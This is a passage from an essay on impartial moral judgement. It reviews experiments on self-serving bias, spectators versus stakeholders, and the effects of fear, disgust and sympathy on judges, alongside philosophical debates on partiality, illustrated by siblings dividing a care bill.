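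Participants on each side tended to overestimate the strength of their own case. Spamann (2024) notes that half an hour of preparation was enough to produce this effect, which led to failed negotiations. Because the experimenters assigned the sides at random, their results are easier to interpret than the evidence from real lawyers. Lawyers' predictions also favour their own clients, but lawyers choose whom to work for and perhaps take the cases they already believe in.

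The guess about the judge's award has a right answer, unlike the question of what is fair. If the motorcyclist's guess is higher than the driver's, at least one of them is wrong. So a stake can distort people's factual beliefs as well as their sense of what they deserve.

In a later version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the testimony, and these pairs settled more often. This is probably because people who already know their role interpret the evidence in their own favour as they read. Greed alone should not have produced the difference, since everyone had the same money at stake once the talks began. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

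The bias can also hurt the people who have it. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports a bargaining experiment in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money. Negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and the larger this bias was, the longer the strike lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a similar bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that supported its case.

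### The same decision with and without a stake

Researchers can also give the same decision to a stakeholder, whose own payoff depends on it, and to a spectator, whose payoff does not. Croson and Konow did this with 300 undergraduates. In the first round, student X divided $10 between himself and student Y, or a random draw divided it for them. An unannounced second round gave the same pair another $20, which was divided by Y in some sessions and by a third student, paid a flat $20, in others. Each of the four combinations had 30 second-round deciders, who said in advance how they would divide the money after every possible first-round split.

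Equalizing X's and Y's totals would have required giving X $10 on average. When chance had divided the first sum, spectators gave X $10.13 and stakeholders gave $8.23. When X had divided it himself, spectators gave him $9.66 and stakeholders gave $6.49. In this last version, thirteen of the thirty stakeholders gave X less than any spectator did, but only one gave him nothing, so a few very selfish people don't explain the difference.

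The spectators also agreed with one another much more than the stakeholders did. When the first sum was divided at random, the spectators' average gifts had a standard deviation of $0.41, compared with $2.45 for the stakeholders.

People with no stake still cared how X had behaved. When X had chosen to leave Y with $4 or less, spectators gave him 24 per cent less than when bad luck had produced the same result, and stakeholders gave him about 40 per cent less. Neither group gave X significantly more when he had chosen to be generous than when chance had produced the same outcome. So spectators, like injured parties, punished unkindness more readily than they rewarded kindness, and if this is a mistake, an impartial judge may make it too.

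But the experiment measures what people did with money, and many who gave X $6 may have believed that $10 would be fair. Croson and Konow did not try to separate self-deception from plain self-interest.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found that people with a personal stake know quite well what others regard as acceptable. At Maastricht University, 76 students played a game in which one member of each pair decided how much of €10 to give the other, while another 38 students did not play. All then rated every possible gift on a four-step scale of social appropriateness, and could earn €10 if their rating matched that of another student in the same role. Among those who had just divided the money, 89 per cent rated keeping all of it "very socially inappropriate", as did 84 per cent of the outsiders. None of the ratings differed significantly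 between the groups.

But these students were predicting what others would say, and people can know the local standard while privately believing it doesn't apply to them. Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, who asked people for their own views of fairness before and after similar games. Those who had acted against their first judgement tended to change it to fit what they had done. If a stake distorts people's own standards more than their knowledge of other people's, Daniel may answer more honestly when asked what the neighbours would think of his offer than when asked whether it is fair.

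### Facts that bring the two sides together

In *The Moral High Ground*, Konow (2008) gave 1,383 students short descriptions of policy disputes and asked what should happen. In one of the six cases, they decided how much a pulp mill should have to cut the waste it discharged into a river. Some students imagined living near the mill, others imagined working there, and a third group, the spectators, read that it was in a different part of the country. When students had only the basic facts, the two sides' average answers were about 14 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. In all six cases, the spectators' average was between those of the two sides.

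Other students also learned what different levels of reduction would mean for the residents and the workers. Across the six cases, morally relevant information of this kind reduced the gap between the sides to less than 3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was about 8 points when students had only irrelevant information, such as the positions of the trade union and the local homeowners' association, and about the same when they had both kinds. Relevant information also made people within each group agree more closely, whether or not they had a stake.

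People with a stake can sometimes judge much as outsiders do if they have the relevant facts and little other information. This may help explain why 27 pages of shared testimony did not bring the motorcyclist and the driver to agree, since each side can find support for its case in a long file. However, Konow's students only had to imagine their stake, and it is easier to be fair about an imaginary job at a pulp mill than about 450 real euros a month.

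The result also depends on how Konow defined "relevant". He classed information as relevant if it significantly changed the spectators' average judgement, and as irrelevant if it made no significant difference to spectators who already had the relevant information. He then tested whether the same information brought the two sides closer together, so the reasoning isn't circular. But his definition leaves the outsiders to decide which facts matter. In the town where nobody counts unpaid care as a cost, telling outsiders about Ruth's fifty hours would not change their answers. Under Konow's method, those hours would be irrelevant, and a mediator who followed it would leave them out of the file.

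### Three procedures and three distributions

An experimenter can remove people's stake in a decision by hiding which position they will occupy, or by giving the decision to somebody who gains nothing by it. In *Whose impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010) compared three such procedures in an experiment with 192 students at a German university. Three members of each group arbitrarily received unequal starting sums, and the task was to divide another 180 units among them, with 100 units worth ten euros. In the most unequal of the twelve rounds, the three began with 0, 20 and 100 units. Giving all three the same final amount meant allocating them 100, 80 and 0 units.

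The "veiled stakeholders" were the three members, who knew the starting sums but not which one was theirs. An "ideal observer" was an outsider who received a fixed payment. An "impartial spectator" was also an outsider whose pay didn't depend on the decision, but she had been given a low, medium or high starting sum through the same arbitrary procedure as the three members. The experimenters thought this experience might produce something like the sympathy of Smith's spectator.

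The ideal observers chose equal final amounts in 68 per cent of their decisions, the veiled stakeholders in 57 per cent and the impartial spectators in 54 per cent. Compared with the ideal observers, the veiled stakeholders left on average 45 per cent more inequality and the impartial spectators 68 per cent more, measured by the standard deviation of the final amounts.

The veiled stakeholders were partly gambling. Each had an equal chance of being any of the three, so her expected share of the 180 units was 60 however she divided them. If she cared only about her expected earnings, she had no reason to prefer one division to another, and her attitude to risk could decide which she chose. Those who described themselves as more willing to take risks did propose more unequal divisions, whereas risk attitude had no significant effect on the divisions proposed by the two kinds of outsider. The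 veil therefore prevented people from favouring themselves, but it made the distribution depend partly on how willing they were to gamble, which is not obviously a better basis for deciding what other people get.

The impartial spectators had a different weakness. When they departed from an equal split, they favoured whoever held the same position as they did. Spectators with a low starting sum gave the low stakeholder about 20 units more than the ideal observers did. The difference was 18 units for the medium position and 7 for the high position, although the statistical evidence for these two was weaker. Like Ruth's aunt, the spectators were not neutral even though they had no money at stake.

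These results do not establish that the ideal observers were right. The observers were students paid a fixed fee, with none of the superhuman knowledge that Firth required. Aguiar and colleagues call the students' decisions unbiased because they assume that justice required equal final amounts, given that the starting sums were arbitrary. That is plausible, but someone who gives each person 60 units because she considers what they already had irrelevant is not favouring anyone either.

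In *From ideals to deals*, Halko and Miettinen (2017) found outsiders divided between these two views. In their experiment in Finland, one participant began with €6 and another with nothing, and an arbitrator with no stake divided a further €12 between them. The two most common choices were to split the €12 equally and to give the poorer participant €9 so that both finished with the same total.

The participants then changed roles. Halko and Miettinen expected former arbitrators to be fairer once they had a stake themselves, but found the opposite. Overall, the former arbitrators' choices were further from what an arbitrator would do than those of stakeholders who had never been arbitrators. First-round arbitrators gave the poorer person €6.94 on average. Among stakeholders who had never been arbitrators, the richer ones gave the poorer person €5.13, and the poorer ones gave themselves €7.43.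 Among former arbitrators, the figures were €5.24 and €8.26.

This is weak evidence that judging others makes people worse at judging themselves. Halko and Miettinen reversed their hypothesis after looking at data from the first 60 participants, and the change was not significant for richer or poorer stakeholders separately. When the two sides had to negotiate, richer stakeholders who had been arbitrators demanded less than other richer stakeholders. Arbitrators gave the poorer person about the same amount whether their own earlier role had been rich or poor.

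### What people choose behind a veil

The ideal observers preferred equality, but having no stake does not seem to have that effect in general. Aguiar and colleagues report an experiment by Stefan Traub and others in which outside umpires minded inequality less than people who imagined receiving one of the incomes. In a questionnaire study by Yoram Amiel and colleagues, detached observers were more willing than involved ones to accept policies that shifted income from the poor to the rich.

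Experiments with a veil of ignorance haven't led participants to agree on a single principle of justice. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found considerable agreement across countries about how to balance several rules of distribution, but little support for Rawls's own principle. Konow reports that a later study by Philip Michelbach and colleagues found more support for it, though people still traded it off against other principles. Most participants seem to want a mixture of merit, equality, efficiency and need, and the mixture changes with the circumstances.

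In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman used the veil as an exercise before moral judgement. Participants first asked themselves what they would want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma. They then judged the dilemma without that assumption. The exercise made them more likely to favour the option that helped more people, both in imaginary life-and-death cases and in a real choice between charities.

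This shows that a few minutes of impartial reasoning can carry over into a later judgement. But much of the effect depends on giving people an equal chance of being any of the six. Someone with five chances in six of being among the five who will otherwise die, and one in six of being the person who must die to save them, improves her own odds of survival by sacrificing the one. Harsanyi would welcome that result. Taurek, who would toss a coin between the one and the five, would say the exercise leaves out his objection, because the one person who dies never had those odds.

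### Spectators who disagree

Spectators often stop dividing money equally when people have earned it. Konow, Saijo and Akai (2020), in *Equity versus Equality*, had people work at a task and then share out the proceeds. Spectators preferred to pay people in proportion to their contributions, while stakeholders chose something between that and equal shares. Stakeholders who had met and talked to the other person divided the money more equally still, and were also more selfish towards people outside their group.

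Ruth and Daniel might behave in the same way. After an evening at their mother's kitchen table, they could well agree on 900 each, while an informed stranger would insist on counting Ruth's hours. The stranger's lack of a stake doesn't by itself show that they are wrong. They may be giving in to embarrassment, or they may know something about what siblings owe each other that a stranger would miss.

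Spectators in different countries also disagree. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden reported in 2020 that American spectators left considerably more inequality between pairs of workers than Norwegian spectators did. Neither group stood to gain anything, so self-interest can't explain the difference. Konow and colleagues, however, conclude that well-informed people largely agree about the rules of fairness, though willingness to act on those rules varied between the groups in their study.

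Even the layout of a form can change what spectators decide. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) recruited 206 spectators in the United States through an online work platform. Each spectator read about two workers who had both turned down a safe $1.40 for a lottery with an even chance of winning $4. One had won and the other had received nothing. In one version of the form, the spectator typed how much to transfer from the winner to the loser, and could enter zero. In the other, the spectator first ticked either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and typed an amount only after choosing to redistribute.

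Both versions allowed the same outcomes, but 12.3 per cent of the spectators transferred nothing in the first version and 38.0 per cent in the second. The average transfer fell from about $1.69 to $1.02. The extra question may have given people a comfortable way to avoid the decision, or led them to think that leaving the money alone was proper. Some may have wanted to save time, though the recorded times don't clearly support this.

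A swap test would miss this effect, because the spectators knew the workers only as X and Y and had no reason to favour either. They may also have had little reason to think hard. Transferring the entire prize just reverses who wins and who loses, yet 12 per cent of spectators did so in the first version, compared with 1 per cent in the second. Some may have been following a principle, but others were probably careless. A stake gives people a motive to study the case as well as a motive to distort the facts. The spectators had neither motive, because they received the same two dollars whatever they decided.

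### Less bias and more truth

The experiments give good reason to think that a stake changes how people read evidence, which rule they find fair and how much they keep. Removing the stake, or hiding it until people have read the case, often brings their judgements closer together. Some of this convergence is clearly an improvement, since the same ten hours can't be worth both $35.24 and $30.29.

The experimenters have no independent standard of fairness, so they measure bias as the difference between the two sides' judgements, or between those of stakeholders and spectators. That difference can be zero even if everyone makes the same mistake.

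Konow also treats an answer that falls between those of the opposing sides as a sign of an unbiased judge. This is reasonable when both sides exaggerate, but sometimes only one of them does. Suppose Daniel's fair share really is 1,350 euros a month, and Ruth, despite her stake, asks him for exactly that. Daniel offers 900. A stranger with nothing to gain who settles on 1,125 would look less biased than either of them, but Ruth would pay 225 euros a month too much.

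## Fear, emotion and calm in moral judgement

Ruth's aunt would probably judge the quarrel over the care bill better if she were less frightened of seeing her sister in a public home. This doesn't mean, as some people conclude, that the best judge would feel nothing at all, because fear could distort judgement even if judging well requires some emotion. Psychologists can test whether fear or anger distorts judgement by frightening or angering people before they judge. To find out whether people judge better without emotions, they need to study people who feel less than others do.

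### How fear and anger could mislead a judge

Fear can make harm seem more likely. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues asked nearly a thousand Americans to dwell on either what frightened or what angered them about the attacks. The frightened group then gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group. If fear leads the aunt to overestimate the chance of a public home, she may accept almost any division of the bill that seems to prevent it, however unfair to Ruth.

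On average, though, Lerner's respondents put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about one in five, which was far too high. Anger lowered their estimates and so made them more accurate, but an emotion can do that without improving anyone's reasoning.

Fear may also narrow attention. Witnesses to an armed robbery often remember the gun well and the robber's face badly. But in 1998 Kerri Pickel found that a man carrying a raw chicken into a hairdresser's had much the same effect on witnesses as a man carrying a gun, so surprise may explain the poor memory for faces better than fear.

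Anger can carry over from one case to another. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock, people who had watched a bully beat up a teenager were harsher towards defendants in unrelated negligence cases. Participants who expected to have to explain their verdicts felt just as angry, but their anger influenced their decisions less. If that result is reliable, a judge can limit the effect of anger without becoming less angry.

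### Judges who had just thought about death

Some psychologists think fear also hardens people's views of outsiders. According to terror management theory, people hold on to the values of their culture to cope with knowing that they will die. A reminder of death should therefore make them harsher towards anyone who violates those values. Sheldon Solomon, who helped develop the theory, told Scientific American that the hostility extends to people who are "merely different".

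In *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989) asked 22 municipal court judges to set bail for a woman charged with prostitution. The judges first filled in questionnaires, supposedly for a study of personality. Half of them also wrote about what would happen to them as they died and what emotions the thought aroused. These judges set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others, who had read the same file.

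In a second experiment, the questions about death raised the average bail from about $78 to $414 among students who disapproved of prostitution, but made no reliable difference among students who were more tolerant of it. The questions did not make students rate the experimenter any worse, which counts against the idea that they had just put students in a bad mood. *Focus theory of normative conduct and terror management theory* reports that the direction of the effect also depends on which values people have in mind. Reminders of death led to harsher bail after participants had thought about security, but thinking about benevolence counteracted this.

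The experiment is not direct evidence about fear, because the judges who had written about death reported no more anxiety on a mood checklist than the others. At most, it suggests that thoughts of death can influence bail decisions.

The study was also very small, with about eleven judges in each group. Only a large difference can reach statistical significance in groups that size, so small studies that report an effect tend to exaggerate it. *Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated a classic experiment from 1994, in which reminders of death had made Americans more defensive about their country. Across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, the effect did not appear, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most ways of analysing the data give positive evidence against an effect. *Mortality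 salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

The reminders do seem to put death in people's minds. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had students at 22 laboratories write about either their own death or dental pain. The students then completed word fragments, such as "COFF" followed by two blanks, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than the others, out of a possible six. Rife and colleagues question whether such a small increase could affect anyone's values.

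These replications did not involve judges or bail, so they don't directly refute the 1989 result. But that result comes from 22 people, and the theory behind it has repeatedly failed its main test. The evidence that fear raises estimates of risk doesn't depend on this theory and is a better reason to worry about the aunt.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Anger is hard to study in isolation because an angry person usually already believes that somebody has done wrong, whereas disgust at a smell involves no such belief. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 experiments in which researchers disgusted people with something unrelated to the case they were judging, such as a foul odour or an unpleasant picture. On average, disgusted participants judged wrongdoing 0.11 standard deviations more harshly, a small difference.

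Even that estimate may be too high. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies but 0.03 in unpublished ones, presumably because researchers and journals prefer positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published studies for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01. Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures, but one of the best-known results of that kind has since failed to replicate. In the original experiment, 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral before judging six moral offences, and those given the bitter drink judged more severely. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* repeated the experiment at several sites. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a register of replications, records the attempt as a failure, with some results in the opposite direction.

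In a more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025) found a larger average effect of 0.30 standard deviations across 61 studies of temporary disgust. They found no clear signs of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed papers, so they could not compare published with unpublished studies, as Landy and Goodwin had. Their search also ended in October 2021, and the results varied enormously between studies. Landy and Goodwin's lower estimate therefore seems safer.

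People who are easily disgusted tend to be more severe moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23. This doesn't show that disgust causes the severity. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) argues that the link isn't specific to disgust, because people sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgements, including non-moral ones.

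So a judge in a smelly courtroom is probably not much worse than a judge in a clean one. We learn little from these experiments about disgust at the act itself, which may be a response to something that matters, as when someone feels sick on reading how a nurse humiliated a patient.

### Sympathy for the defendant

Judges in court are also supposed to disregard their sympathies. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Some judges read about a more sympathetic defendant than others did, although the differences were legally irrelevant. The experimenters also varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant.

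Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and matters of policy but never the defendant's personal characteristics. Perhaps the judges didn't notice their sympathy or knew they shouldn't mention it, but in either case someone who read only their reasons would have missed it.

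The experiment involved only 32 judges, and later results are mixed. After registering their hypotheses in advance, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. The first experiment used a war crimes case, which may arouse stronger feelings than a car accident, but its result may also have been partly luck. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and estimated that irrelevant facts about the defendant mattered more than precedent. Because precedent barely mattered, this does not mean that the irrelevant facts had a large effect.

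*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) found that the decisions of 91 law students followed the law rather than their sympathies, while those of 31 federal judges followed their sympathies rather than the law. The language model GPT-4o resembled the students when Posner and Saran gave it the war crimes case in *Judge AI* (2025). In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Holste and Spamann conclude that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to show how courts decide. Their conclusion is a reason for caution about experiments in which students play the judge.

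Following the law more closely doesn't necessarily make someone a better moral judge. In another experiment, trial judges were more willing to cancel a credit-card debt when the debtor had spent the money on caring for a sick relative than when they had spent it on a holiday. The law treated the two debts alike, but many people would think the reason for borrowing mattered morally. The researchers, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quote Justice William Brennan's view that a judge's passionate responses are a desirable part of judging. They also quote Justice Robert Jackson, who compared the dispassionate judge to Santa Claus.

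### People who feel less

If emotion only hindered moral judgement, people with less of it should judge better. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the forehead that helps connect feelings with decisions, can leave people with normal intelligence but little compassion, shame or guilt. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with this damage. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the baby's parent can save the rest only by smothering it.

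The patients approved of such sacrifices more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain did. They agreed with the others about harming someone for selfish reasons, and about dilemmas in which the harm was less direct. A utilitarian might say that the damage had removed a prejudice, since smothering the baby leaves more people alive.

But the same kind of damage affects other judgements too. In a bargaining experiment by Koenigs and Daniel Tranel, these patients turned down unfair offers of money more often than other people did, although refusing left them with nothing, which doesn't look like calm calculation. In 2010 Young and colleagues asked nine patients about failed attempts to do harm, such as giving a friend what one wrongly believes to be poison. The patients judged these attempts more leniently than healthy people did. Smith's onlookers also let luck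 influence their verdicts, but these patients seem to go further. Groups of six or nine patients are small, and their injuries may affect more than emotion, but the findings hardly support the claim that less feeling makes a better judge.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in healthy people. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported in 2011 that students who approved of sacrificing one person to save several tended to score higher on measures of psychopathy, readiness to manipulate others and belief that life has no meaning. They warned researchers not to treat these answers as a sign of good moral judgement, but did not conclude that utilitarianism is false.

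Two people can approve of killing one person to save five for quite different reasons. Suppose someone's concern for the five has a strength of 5 and her reluctance to kill the one has a strength of 8, so she refuses. If her concern rises to 10, she will approve because she cares more about the five. If her reluctance drops to 3 instead, she will also approve, but she will care no more about anyone than before.

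Guy Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that approving of sacrifice in these dilemmas has little to do with impartial concern. In their studies, people who approved of more sacrifices gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were also no more likely to think that people should make sacrifices to help distant strangers. Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that the dilemmas can still reveal concern for the greater good if researchers measure it separately from reluctance to do harm. They found that people with stronger antisocial traits were less reluctant to do harm but not more concerned about good outcomes. The two groups disagree about what to call "utilitarian", but on both accounts a callous person can give the answer an impartial person might give, without weighing anyone's interests impartially.

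### Does a good judge need emotions?

Firth ruled out jealousy and personal hatred in his observer, but not horror at cruelty. His critic Jonathan Harrison based his theory on an ideal moral reaction, but still wanted it to come from a dispassionate being. In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) argues that the being must be passionate, because passion motivates action and keeps moral decisions within human reach.

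Her point about motivation is stronger for people who must act than for those who only judge. A referee can make the right call without caring who wins, but still has to care about getting it right. Someone indifferent to everyone involved may not bother to find out what Ruth does for fifty hours a month. Her other point is about which observer we can usefully imitate. We can try to be as calm as the informed stranger, but few of us know how to react to cruelty without any feeling, or would trust our judgement if we managed it.

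Jesse Prinz makes a more radical claim. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) he argues that to believe something is wrong is to have a sentiment against it. By a sentiment he means a disposition to feel emotions, such as anger when others do it and guilt when we do it ourselves. A person can therefore believe that theft is wrong while feeling quite calm, as long as the disposition is there. On this view, a judge with no emotional dispositions couldn't make moral judgements at all, although she could predict other people's. (Some researchers think software could do the work of these emotions in another way.)

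Prinz drew some of his evidence from experiments on disgust, including the one with the bitter drink, which he co-authored. The failed replications weaken that support but don't refute his theory, since a bitter taste could leave verdicts unchanged even if moral beliefs consist of sentiments. He also relied on reports that psychopaths can't distinguish moral rules from conventions. In 2012, however, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found that prisoners with high psychopathy scores could do so about as well as other prisoners. Prinz can answer that such people only know what others call wrong. That may be true, but this reply makes the theory difficult to test, because any correct answer from an unemotional person could count as imitation.

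Even if Prinz is right, a judge needs more than feelings, since a lynch mob has those too. A more promising standard is that her emotions should fit the case. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), explain that fear fits what is dangerous, whether or not it is useful or virtuous to feel it. A soldier's fear may fit his situation and still get him killed. Smith's idea of propriety is similar, since his spectator disapproves of too little grief as well as too much.

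A fitting emotion can still mislead a judge if it concerns a different question. The aunt's fear may be reasonable if the public home is dreadful and her sister is likely to end up there, but it has no bearing on what Daniel owes Ruth. She should consider the danger when the family discusses where her sister will live, and try to leave it aside when they discuss how to share the bill. A judge's feeling should therefore be a response to a fact that bears on the verdict, and roughly in proportion to that fact. The judges' sympathy for the debtor who cared for a sick relative may pass this test as a moral response, even though they were legally required to ignore it.

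Ruth can't establish that Daniel's offer is unfair just by pointing out that her anger is fitting. Anger is fitting only if somebody has done wrong, so she would first have to know that he has wronged her. For the same reason, a philosopher who wants to explain wrongness by the reactions of an ideal observer can't simply require those reactions to be fitting. Fittingness also doesn't settle the case of the letter, where Anna's horror at cruelty and Bruno's dislike of broken promises are both fitting.

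Ruth can still check her anger by asking whether she would be as angry with a stranger who made his own sister the same offer, and whether learning that Daniel is paying for his daughter's treatment makes any difference. If her anger disappears after a good night's sleep, it probably came from tiredness. But her brother should ask about the hours before telling her to calm down if she is still angry a week later and gets angrier whenever she adds them up.

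## What an impartial judge may overlook

Some critics of impartiality think a judge could go wrong even if she has no stake in the care bill, knows all the figures and feels nothing out of proportion to the facts. Their reason is that part of what matters is hard to see from outside.

### One thought too many

In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a palace on fire, with time to rescue either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would have saved the archbishop, because his writing would improve the lives of thousands of readers. He thought this would be right even if the chambermaid were his wife or mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his question: "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'"?

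Godwin has no favourites here and may have all his facts right, but most readers feel that he has missed something. Bernard Williams suggested in 1981 what it might be. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. According to Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), Williams thought that the man should save her simply because she is his wife. If he stops to consider what morality requires, he has "one thought too many", even if he correctly concludes that husbands in his position are allowed to save their wives and dives in a second later. His wife would survive, but she might be hurt to learn how he had decided.

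Troy Jollimore goes further and argues that the man should think of nothing but his wife. Raja Halwani replies that this "sounds terrible". A man can act because his wife is drowning and still be able to think of other things. If he thinks only of her, he will take the only lifebelt within reach, even if it is keeping a child afloat.

Marcia Baron, who defends Kant's ethics, offers a way to keep what is right in both views. Duty can limit what the husband is prepared to do without being what moves him. He needn't think about morality while he swims, as long as he is the kind of man who wouldn't take the child's lifebelt. That seems a good answer to Williams, because the extra thought only has to occur to the husband when something is wrong.

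### Impartial rules for partial people

The usual reply on behalf of the impartial judge is that she can approve of people who aren't impartial. Brian Barry complained in 1995 that philosophers like Godwin extend to the whole of life a standard that common sense applies only to judges and bureaucrats at work. On Barry's view, impartiality belongs at a second level, where we ask which rules everybody could reasonably accept. Those rules can leave people free to favour their families at the first level, in what they do from day to day. A judge who was choosing rules for everyone would surely let husbands save their wives, since nearly everyone wants to come first with somebody. (Hare's two levels of thinking lead to a similar result by way of everyone's preferences.)

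An impartial rule can allow people to favor their family and friends, but it is less clear that the rule captures their reasons for doing so. Suppose Ruth visits her mother in the rain, and her mother asks why she came. Ruth could answer that nobody could reasonably reject a rule that lets daughters put their mothers first. That may be true, and it may explain why she isn't wronging the old woman downstairs, whom she doesn't visit, but Ruth came because her mother was alone.

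Philosophers disagree about what a reason like Ruth's rests on, though none of the accounts below involves a rule. Williams connected it with the commitments that give a person a reason to go on living. Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler base it on the value of the relationship. Simon Keller thinks the reason lies in the mother herself, and that the relationship is a background condition that makes her loneliness a reason for Ruth in particular. Keller's account is probably closest to what Ruth would say, since she is thinking about her mother, not their relationship or her own life.

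Barry's defenders can answer that what moves us to act often differs from what justifies the act. A driver who brakes for a child isn't thinking about the traffic laws either. That is fair, but another case is harder for them. Suppose old people turned out to be happier on the whole when trained strangers visited them instead of their families. A judge who chose rules impartially would then tell families to stay away. If Ruth's reason came from the old rule, she would no longer have any reason to go. Most of us would say she still had one, even if there was now a better reason to stay at home.

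The judge might reply that she would never make such a rule, because she would count the loss of those visits against it. That may be true, but then she already thinks, as Ruth did, that the bond between a mother and daughter matters before any rule protects it. The two-level view therefore seems to give the right answers in ordinary cases but get the order of explanation wrong. People have these reasons for partiality before we allow it, and the reasons are part of why we do.

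A stranger can see that Ruth has a special reason to visit her mother without having any such reason himself, so the existence of such reasons doesn't show that a partial judge would be better. If Godwin made a mistake, it was to demand that everyone act as impartially as he judged, and he could have corrected it while still judging impartially.

### Cottingham's defence of partiality

In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham wants to do without the impartial standpoint as a foundation. He argues that we find things valuable through our own commitments, so a good life grows "from the inside outwards". His main opponents, including Nagel, think that only impartiality can support respect for everyone. Nagel holds that, viewed impersonally, every life matters enormously and none matters more than any other.

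Cottingham's counterexample is Gerard, a football hooligan with no talents who likes to drink a lot of beer and then kick some heads in. If a bus kills Gerard, a detached observer may see no reason to think the world has lost as much as when a great pianist dies, just as Godwin thought the archbishop worth more than his chambermaid. Gerard's friends may miss him, and so may a relative who has nobody else, but they are not detached. An observer who wanted humanity to achieve as much as possible might even decide to enslave people like Gerard.

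Cottingham is right that impartiality alone doesn't guarantee equal weighting. But Gerard is no safer among people who care mainly about those close to them, since the pianist's family has no more reason to worry about Gerard than the observer has. Cottingham therefore defends a constrained partiality. The owner of a family firm may make his nephew a director, because the firm is his. But a judge may not decide a case in favour of her cousin, and a pope may not make his nephew a cardinal, because they hold these powers in trust, and using them to favour relatives would be like giving their child somebody else's bicycle.

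This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it relies on other people's rights, which Cottingham admits a partialist can't simply assume. He tries to derive them from the virtues. He suggests that someone who habitually uses strangers as tools won't be capable of the best kind of friendship, because kindness and generosity are deep habits of feeling that a person can't turn on only at home. He considers a concentration camp guard who finishes work at five and goes home to a family that finds him affectionate and generous. Cottingham thinks the guard only imitates virtue and that his feelings must be stunted, but he concedes that he has no watertight argument for this.

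Even if he is right about the guard's feelings, that can't be the main thing wrong with the guard's life. The prisoners have a claim on him whether or not his cruelty makes him a worse father. An impartial judge can start from that claim, provided she considers the prisoners.

### What Ruth knows and the council doesn't

The council in Ruth's town meets on Tuesdays at half past five, and any resident may speak. Ruth never goes because she is giving her mother supper then. No councillor meant to keep her away. They all have free evenings and assumed that everyone else did too. A swap test would not reveal the problem, because the timetable would also keep Daniel away if he did the cooking.

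In 1990 the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that this kind of mistake is built into the ideal of impartiality, which she called "an idealist fiction". Everyone judges from some position in society, and nobody can stand outside all positions and understand every one of them. On this view, people who claim to do so are likely to present the outlook of whoever is in charge as everyone's. Seyla Benhabib made a similar charge against moral theories from Hobbes to Rawls, which she thought took the experience of white men with property or a profession as the experience of human beings in general.

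Susan Moller Okin pointed out that Rawls said little in *A Theory of Justice* about how families divide work and money, and often wrote as if heads of households were the people who needed justice. Someone could follow Rawls's procedure honestly and never consider who does the housework. Rawls changed his views somewhat in later work, in response to critics like Okin.

People who suffer a wrong have more occasion to notice it. A councillor can go years without thinking about when carers eat, but Ruth is reminded every Tuesday. Sometimes those who suffer a wrong also have to find the words for it. The term "sexual harassment" dates from the 1970s, when American women compared what had happened to them at work. Many onlookers had seen the same behaviour and thought it was flirting.

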